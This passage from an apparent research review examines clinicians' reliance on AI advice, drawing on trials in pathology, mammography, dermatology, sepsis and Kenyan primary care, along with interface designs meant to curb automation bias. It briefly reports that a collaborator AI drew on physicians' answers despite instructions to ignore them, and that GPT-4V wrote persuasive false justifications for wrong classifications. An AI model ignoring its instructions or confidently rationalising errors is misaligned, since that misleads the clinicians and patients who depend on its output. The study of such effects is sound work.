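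The choice of denominator also explains much of the contrast with a far more alarming result from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

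These percentages count the mammograms with wrong suggestions separately. Over all 50 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists' drop of 36.8 points comes to about nine lost ratings per 100, not far from the pathologists' 7 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Their drop, like the one in the Qazi trial, may therefore partly reflect help from right advice.

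The AI model may not have caused all 38 reversals in the pathology experiment. A pathologist who estimates 27 per cent one day might easily estimate 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice, and nobody repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't show how often that happens. For the same reason, the model may not have caused all 29 changes from a wrong answer to the model's right one. Taken at face value, the counts mean that switching to the model's side of the threshold did more harm than good.

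Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Both results can be true because any move towards the right percentage reduces the average error, but only a move across the 25 per cent line counts as a reversal. A pathologist who revises an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent when the truth is 55 becomes much more accurate but stays above the line. Which result matters more depends on how the hospital uses the estimate. That revision makes no difference if the hospital only needs to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for the DNA test.

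An editorial published with the Jabbour study had predicted that time pressure would worsen errors from automation bias. In the pathology experiment, participants made half of the 38 reversals under the ten-second limit and half without it, so the limit had no visible effect on their number. It may have made them more serious, since the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence. A countdown also poorly imitates the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

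Participants gave the model's estimate considerable weight. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.44 and their own first estimate 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues also report an average reliance score of 0.51, but they calculated it with a variant of the weight-of-advice measure that ignores the direction of change. Someone who first answers 40 per cent, sees a model estimate of 60 and then answers 30 would score 0.25 for reliance, despite having moved away from the advice. The coefficients are therefore better evidence that participants moved towards the model's estimates. They moved less when the estimates were poor, so they could recognise bad advice to some extent, but not well enough to disregard it.

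Experienced doctors sometimes resist wrong advice much better than this. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 per cent, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu argues that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. However, even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

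### Outcomes that contradict the model

A doctor who has no relevant knowledge might still learn from experience that a model is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. Each patient was labelled, supposedly by an AI system, as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

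In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians gave it to 89 per cent of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive to it but to only 56 per cent of the others, and so withheld it from many who would have benefited. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was accurate for the other patients, at 51, but too high for the supposedly sensitive ones, at 69.5.

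The physicians' own decisions made the mistake harder to notice. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48 per cent of the others, only because more of the highly sensitive group got the drug. A physician who remembered how many patients in each group had recovered, but not which ones had got the drug, would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

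The second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this source of confusion. The drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so patients labelled highly sensitive recovered as often as the others, no matter who was treated. The physicians still gave the drug to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. The correct rating was now 0, but their ratings averaged 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the others.

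This was probably because the physicians paid attention to recoveries after treatment. A typical physician would have seen about 16 highly sensitive patients take the drug and recover, compared with about eight of the others. But most of the 25 or so patients who went without the drug also recovered, which was the evidence that it was useless. Consistent with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug to more patients in a group tended to rate it as more effective in that group. The effect may not have much to do with AI, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users in a study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI.

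It may have been reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors usually work with classifications that specialists have tested on far more than 60 patients, and it would be dangerous to abandon one after a short run of poor results. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians' behaviour could reflect sensible deference, but argue that their effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. That argument is strongest for the second experiment, in which physicians rated a useless drug as more than moderately effective after seeing untreated patients recover as often as treated ones.

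The setting was also artificial because the physicians could not examine a patient, read a history or choose a different treatment. The researchers relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. Still, the experiments cast doubt on whether giving clinicians feedback is enough to correct a bad model. The feedback did not help much, even though it was immediate and complete, which it almost never is in medicine.

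### Good advice left unused

Other trials suggest that doctors can gain little from a model that performs better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes. About half were residents, doctors still in specialist training. All could use conventional sources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, with no errors planted in its answers.

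The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it had 74 per cent. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a slight harm. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92 per cent.

UVA Health's account, Joshua Barney's *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, describes the same trial as the Goh paper, not a second one that confirms it. The account attributes the work to Andrew Parsons and colleagues, but Parsons co-authored the Goh paper, and the figures come from the same 50 physicians.

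The scores do not show whether the physicians rejected excellent advice or never obtained it. When Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, they wrote the prompt themselves, refined it over several rounds and supplied the whole vignette with the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model once at most, so some may never have obtained the model's full analysis. One would have to compare each conversation with the final answer to tell which happened in each case.

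The size of the model's lead is also uncertain. Its score came from three attempts at each of six cases, and the confidence interval for its advantage over physicians without GPT-4 ran from 2 to 30 points. The grading may have favoured the model. Physicians earned points for writing down findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and a busy doctor may leave out an obvious point that a language model will include. Goh and colleagues graded reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so a score of 92 per cent does not mean that the model was right about 92 per cent of patients.

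*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* provides clearer evidence that doctors leave good advice unused. Cardiologists reported on heart scans with and without help from an AI system that used the scan measurements. The system correctly identified every confirmed case of severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases. Their reporting changed little with the AI's help, especially among the most experienced. They did not have to write prompts, so poor prompting cannot explain this result, as it might the GPT-4 result. The AI did make their reports quicker and more consistent with one another.

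Experience seems to protect doctors from bad advice but also to keep them from using good advice. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions best, and the most experienced cardiologists were the least inclined to change their habits when the AI was right. A hospital that simply encourages its senior doctors to trust AI either more or less will probably reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

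The results were better for treatment and testing decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five vignettes that revealed information in stages. Half of the physicians again had GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. They scored 43.0 per cent on average, compared with 35.7 per cent for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 per cent, about the same as the physicians who used it, although the confidence interval allowed a difference of 7 to 9 points in either direction.

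Matching the model was also easier than in the diagnosis trial. There, physicians would have needed to gain about 18 points to reach GPT-4's median score, whereas here the average score had to rise by only about eight. A matching score also doesn't show that participants used the advice selectively, because they could have reached the same score by copying the answers as by combining good advice with their own knowledge.

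Physicians with GPT-4 wrote longer answers and spent about two minutes more on each case. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the GPT-4 group's advantage fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for correct suggestions and took nothing off for wrong ones, so physicians could score higher by adding more of the chatbot's ideas. A separate check for harmful answers found broadly similar results in the two groups. Graders judged 4.2 per cent of the GPT-4 group's answers highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9 per cent of the other group's, but they judged fewer of the GPT-4 group's answers moderately likely to do so.

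Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded physicians' answers before and after advice. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest discomfort, who was a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the rest, and answered four multiple-choice questions. For two of the questions, the researchers then showed them a reply prepared in advance with GPT-4, and for the other two the physicians could question GPT-4 themselves. After the advice, average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians who saw the man and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw the woman.

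The physicians in the chest-pain experiment were willing to change their minds, which makes stubbornness a less convincing general explanation for the results of the diagnosis trial. They received a direct answer to their question, while the physicians in the diagnosis trial had to extract one from a conversation. But the chest-pain experiment used only one patient and did not test whether physicians would resist bad advice. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

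On the first question, only 12 per cent of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62 per cent wanted a stress test within two or three days. The GPT-4 reply they then saw recommended the emergency department. When the researchers entered the same prompts a year later, in May 2024, ChatGPT had been updated and sometimes recommended the stress test, which had been the physicians' most common mistake.

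### What vignettes can and cannot show

In a vignette experiment, researchers can vary the advice at random, as Qazi and colleagues did, to show whether it causes doctors to change their decisions. They can also establish the right answer beforehand, which they often cannot determine from hospital records, even years later.

A vignette experiment cannot show how often the harm occurs in practice, largely because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in half of the vignettes given to one of Qazi's groups and for 12 of the 50 mammograms. Suppose that doctors who would have been right alone follow wrong advice 30 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong in half of all cases can then turn at most 15 per cent of decisions from right to wrong, compared with at most 0.6 per cent for a model that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases.

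Even that 30 per cent might not hold outside the experiment. Doctors who rarely see a model make a mistake may stop looking for mistakes and defer to it more often. They may also be more careful with a real patient than with a written case. These effects work in opposite directions, and a vignette study can't show which is larger.

Researchers also select the cases. Goh and colleagues wanted a demanding test of diagnosis, so they excluded simple cases, along with exceedingly rare ones. Ordinary clinics see many patients whom both doctor and model could easily diagnose, and advice is unlikely to help or harm them.

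A doctor reading a vignette also skips part of the usual work, because someone has already decided which symptoms matter, whereas a real patient may forget to mention the important one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to practice by having the AI offer suggestions while physicians are still questioning a simulated patient. Vignettes also leave no chance to correct a wrong diagnosis later. Care usually continues after a real consultation, and in a hospital a blood test the next morning may correct the diagnosis before the patient is harmed.

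Vignettes are also a poor guide to how often clinicians will consult a model. About 30 per cent of the physicians in Qazi's study did not consult ChatGPT, even though they had just been trained to use such tools and had 75 minutes for six patients. Only a study in a working clinic can measure how many would consult it with a queue of patients waiting.

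## Experiments that change how the advice is presented

Vignettes are better suited to testing whether people make better use of the same advice when it is presented differently. Researchers have tried warning people about doubtful advice, explaining the advice, making people answer before they see it, and giving them less detail. Any of these changes can have drawbacks, because people who become more suspicious may also reject good advice, and checking takes time.

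### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up their earlier trial of planted errors. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone faced three recommendations with deliberate errors. Half also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a red, orange or green light.

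Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that score averages all six vignettes and the cues made no difference on the three with sound advice, the gain on the three with flawed advice was about 15 points. The overall score doesn't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject some sound advice. If they did, the gain on the vignettes with flawed advice was larger.

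The trial also cannot show how much each cue contributed, because no group saw only one of them. The cues probably worked differently. The light could show a physician where the errors were, whereas the accuracy figure was the same for every vignette and could only make a physician more careful in general.

According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, the researchers planned to set the light for each recommendation by asking three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in it and averaging the answers. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between.

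A physician who saw a red light therefore learnt that a panel of models had flagged the recommendation as doubtful. This is new medical evidence, so the physician could have scored higher by distrusting every red recommendation without reading any of them more closely. The gain may thus come from a second opinion, although the cues were meant to encourage scrutiny. Flawed recommendations with a green light would help test this. Physicians would still catch some of those errors if they had become more careful, but would miss them if they relied on the light.

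The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in a hospital. Researchers had inserted mistakes into the recommendations GPT-5.1 rated, and a model can probably spot someone else's mistakes more easily than its own. The other two models might also share some of GPT-5.1's real mistakes. If the light turned green beside a wrong diagnosis, the physician could be worse off than with no light.

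Reading a light takes a second, so most of the time physicians would lose to it would come from false warnings. Under the planned rule, a sound recommendation would get an orange light if even one model's confidence was 99 per cent instead of 100. Physicians who saw orange lights all day would probably learn to ignore them.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is supposed to let people check the advice for themselves. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this in the skin-image study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone saw a model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images,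 or a written explanation by a language model. The prediction was right for ten of the 12 photographs.

Without AI, these lay people were right 69.7 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each format added or took away.

| What people saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
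| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the 21-point loss that gets quoted, 14.6 points came from the wrong prediction alone, and the written explanation added 6.5. The explanation also added 4.8 points to the gain from right predictions. It gave better results overall than the bare prediction because right predictions were five times as common as wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, either format would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 60 per cent.

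The explanations made people more willing to follow the classifier but no better at telling when they should. This is less surprising because the explanations were poor evidence that the classifier was right. After it classified a photograph, a language model, GPT-4V, wrote a justification for the result, whether or not it was correct. When the classifier mislabelled a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole was asymmetrical and that its colour and border looked suspicious.

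Lay people also had no easy way to check such claims. Someone who cannot recognise a melanoma will probably struggle to judge whether a border is suspiciously irregular. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease themselves. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5 per cent of cases. A prediction without an explanation raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, so the explanation may have had no effect or may even have reduced the benefit.

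The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the prediction was wrong, but it was only 11.5 per cent, so it had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence that physicians would resist wrong advice about diseases they usually recognise.

The written explanations did help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable in practice because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist. Participants could not make referrals, so their accuracy scores don't include this benefit.

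A different kind of explanation may improve accuracy more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the brief answer. Those who saw the ranked list were the least accurate of the three groups. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the reasons given were sound. For the other formats, the figure was about 25 to 31 per cent.

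But changing the format also changed the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it answered briefly, and 65 per cent when it ranked five diagnoses, counting only the first. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore reflect better advice. The step-by-step format stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for this, but its advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, so the figures for wrong advice rest on very few examples. The step-by-step advice was also about three times as long as the brief answer, at 189 words compared with 63.

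### Who answers first

Commit-first designs make people give their own answer before they see the advice, so the advice cannot shape it. According to *AI Watchdog*, research on one-off decisions has found that such "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias in people's decisions, especially among those who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

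In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians consult an AI either before or after giving their own answer. They used the vignettes from the Goh trial, in which access to ChatGPT had made almost no difference. Physicians pasted each vignette into a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first, pasted that answer in with the vignette, and then saw the AI's view.

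The software then compared the two views in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. This comparison appeared automatically when the physician had gone first and was optional when the AI had gone first. Physicians could discuss the case with the AI before giving a final answer.

Physicians scored an average of 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they averaged 75 per cent. On the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. Physicians who went first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 in the AI-first group. The gap widened to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded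 six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

In this trial, committing first added about a minute per case and had no visible benefit. One likely reason is that the AI was better at these vignettes than the physicians. It averaged 87 per cent alone and its advice contained no planted errors, so physicians who started from its answer usually started from a good one. A commit-first rule should be more useful when the model is often wrong and the person has a reasonable chance of being right.

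The other reason is that the AI's second opinion was not independent. The physician's answer was already in the conversation, and the AI drew on it despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. The AI was therefore less likely to challenge a physician who had overlooked the right diagnosis. Software could avoid this by running the model on the vignette alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

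Among the physicians who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in only 12. As in the chest-pain experiment, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the advice.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement on the Goh trial. GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, so a better model does not explain the improvement. But the physicians in the Everett trial also pasted in the whole vignette, so they did not need to write a good prompt, and only 8 per cent of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the Goh trial. To show that the comparison of views helped, a trial would need another group that pasted the same vignettes into a version of the AI without that comparison.

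The skin-image study also varied whether the person or the AI answered first, and final accuracy was again about the same for both lay people and physicians. Xu and colleagues still recommend that people answer first, because more participants seemed to defer when the AI answered first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first order.

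That classification is rough because it covers anyone who was right only when the AI was right, and each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who rejected the AI's answer on both images but guessed the wrong disease would count as deferential, and with an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent this must have happened often. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a gentler version of commit-first, in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This would give the user something to investigate instead of an answer to accept, but neither trial tested it.

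### Why less detail can help

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested showing people less of a model's output. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, showed them simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them ten cents for each right decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or refusing someone who had not. Each specialist judged ten applications without AI, ten with a model's score from 0 to 100 for the chance of repayment, and thirty with only a message about whether the score was above or below a cutoff, ten each for cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70.

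The specialists were right 74 per cent of the time when they knew only whether the score was above 50. They were right about 70 per cent of the time with the exact score and 68 per cent without AI. The simpler message also saved about three seconds per application. Setting the threshold at 30 or 70 instead was no better than showing no score.

This is surprising, because anyone who sees a score of 55 also knows that it is above 50. It happened because specialists gave too much weight to their own estimates. For example, a specialist who averages their own estimate with the model's might think an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of repaying, while the model puts it at 55. The average is 47.5, so the specialist refuses the loan. If the screen shows only "above 50", the specialist has to guess the score, and a typical score above 50 might be 75. The average is then 57.5, so the specialist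 approves the loan.

The simpler message corrects the mistake by making a weak recommendation look as strong as a typical one, but it also makes a strong recommendation look weaker. Suppose the specialist's estimate is 20 and the model's is 95. A specialist who sees the full score gets an average of 57.5 and approves the application. A specialist who sees only "above 50" treats it as 75, gets an average of 47.5 and refuses. The method therefore helps only if it leads specialists to follow more good advice than it leads them to reject. In the experiment it did, mainly by helping specialists approve creditworthy applicants they were unsure about.

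The cutoff must be where the decision should change. A specialist who earns the same for a correct approval as for a correct refusal should approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. "Above 30" and "below 70" therefore each include both applicants to approve and applicants to refuse. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should set the cutoff at 80.

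Dreyfuss and Hoong chose a setting that favours this approach. The model had access to everything the specialists saw, so they had nothing to add, and following it every time would have produced 82 per cent accuracy. A loan officer who has interviewed the borrower may have information that the model lacks. The officer then needs to know whether the score is 51 or 99, because the interview might justify overriding a 51 but not a 99. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows in a related theoretical model that biased reasoning is hardest to fix by redesigning information in the decisions where the information is most valuable.

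*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants underweighted the model, as the lending specialists did. It attributes this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. Hiding the model's confidence might therefore keep up their effort, but they would no longer see which cases need it.

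When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, the largest group, 69, wanted the full score, while 45 wanted a simple message and 35 wanted no AI. Specialists who had never used AI were more likely to refuse it.

A single recommendation also did well in an experiment with a much worse AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult vignettes about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Depending on the group, the AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed one to three to avoid. The researchers expected the lists to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more to decide.

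Physicians chose an optimal treatment, as judged by a panel of five experts, in 47.1 per cent of decisions without AI. They did so in 56.3 per cent with a single AI recommendation, 47.9 per cent with options to consider and 42.9 per cent with options to avoid. None of the formats differed significantly from no AI, but physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid. Following the single recommendation every time would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8 per cent of decisions.

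Physicians did better than the advice partly by adapting it. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and drugs on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 25.5 per cent for physicians without AI. Those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. A hospital would record each of these choices as an override, even though the recommendation may have helped the physician reach it.

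The physicians were less discerning about copying the recommendation. Their choice exactly matched the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions, up from 8.0 per cent without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation helped because it prompted physicians to reassess the patient. There is little direct evidence for this, because only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision, but that feeling might fade after a few hundred recommendations.

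## Randomised trials in working clinics

Trials in working clinics can follow the health of real patients, while experiments with written cases can show whether a doctor chooses the treatment that experts prefer. Researchers usually give the software to a random half of the clinicians and leave the model's ordinary mistakes in place, so the trial measures the software's overall effect on care. To learn about deference as well, they have to check the model's output and the clinician's subsequent action in each case.

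### Treatment failures at Penda Health

Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the redesigned AI Consult, the tool that automatically checks the patient record in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Six experienced family physicians in Kenya then judged which patients had suffered a treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

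Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher (0.55 to 1.08).

The unadjusted percentages slightly favour care without the tool and the adjusted ratio favours care with it, probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. In an invented example, treatment fails for 3 per cent of patients at one clinic and 1 per cent at another, whether or not the clinician has the tool. Clinicians with the tool see 1,000 patients at the first clinic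 and 100 at the second, while the others see 400 and 600. The failure rates are then 2.8 per cent with the tool and 1.8 per cent without it, so the tool looks harmful only because its users saw most of their patients at the clinic with more failures.

The adjusted estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

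Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Their conclusion that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is a little too strong, because the results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

The tool may also have influenced the control group. The trial began four days after an earlier study ended in almost the same clinics, and about half of the clinicians in that study had used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Any who then joined the trial's control group would have brought what they had learned from using it. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases.

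The family physicians reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes when clinicians had the tool. On each measure, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high. But clinicians could copy the model's advice into the record, and more specific checks of their care found little change. For example, they prescribed antibiotics to 76 per cent of feverish patients with the tool and 79 per cent without it, and they were no more likely to diagnose or treat high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed an improvement.

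### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which mark problems the model classifies as safety-critical, and rated 91.8 per cent of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5 per cent of the alerts fully, 57.3 per cent partly and 23.2 per cent not at all. The panel judged 71.6 per cent of these decisions unjustified. The table gives the breakdown from the trial's flow diagram.

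| Panel's judgement | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Clinicians rejected 40 per cent of the unsafe alerts outright, compared with 22 per cent of the safe ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. Because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, the share of unsafe alerts that clinicians would fully follow could plausibly be from about 12 to 36 per cent.

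Clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Of the 232 outright rejections, 206 were of safe advice and 17 of unsafe advice. Following all of those alerts would have been better for patients unless following an unsafe alert does more than about 12 times as much harm as ignoring a safe one. That is possible, because some red alerts only flag a vital sign missing from the record, and ignoring one may do the patient no harm, whereas a wrong drug could cause serious harm. The panel rated whether advice was safe to follow, but not how much it mattered.

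In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician followed part of the advice, so the 71.6 per cent figure is not the share of alerts that clinicians ignored. If an alert recommends a blood test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, a clinician who arranges two of the three has followed it partly. The panel approved of only 15 per cent of decisions to follow an alert partly.

The panel may have judged clinicians mainly by whether the advice was good. Clinicians fully followed 180 safe alerts, and the panel judged that 180 decisions to fully follow an alert were justified. The diagram does not trace individual cases all the way through, so the match could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the panel approved of following advice whenever the advice turned out to be safe. Fok and Weld would call this outcome-graded reliance. Judging decisions this way does not show whether the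 clinician had a good reason at the time.

A panel working from records often cannot know why a clinician did not follow the model's advice. The patient may have refused the blood test or been unable to pay for it, or the pharmacy may have run out of the drug. If the clinician did not write this down, a sensible decision looks like an unexplained refusal. The model lacks the same information because it works from the same record. If a clinician sees a child playing happily in the consulting room but types only "fever and vomiting", both the model and the panel may rate the child as sicker than the clinician does. The panel had also seen the model's advice, which may have influenced its view of the case.

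Records can also make clinicians look more compliant than they are. A clinician who copies "return if symptoms worsen" into the notes appears to have followed the advice, even if they didn't tell the patient. An observer in the room could notice the omission.

Reviewing red alerts also cannot reveal omission errors, in which the tool fails to suggest a safer course when a clinician makes a mistake. The earlier Penda study found three examples in reports of safety problems: clinicians misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and missed a positive test for a stomach infection.

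### The earlier study with OpenAI

That study, by Korom and colleagues, produced more favourable results. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, and about half of the clinicians used AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the panel's ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) from March onwards than those without it. They also made 32 per cent fewer errors in history-taking.

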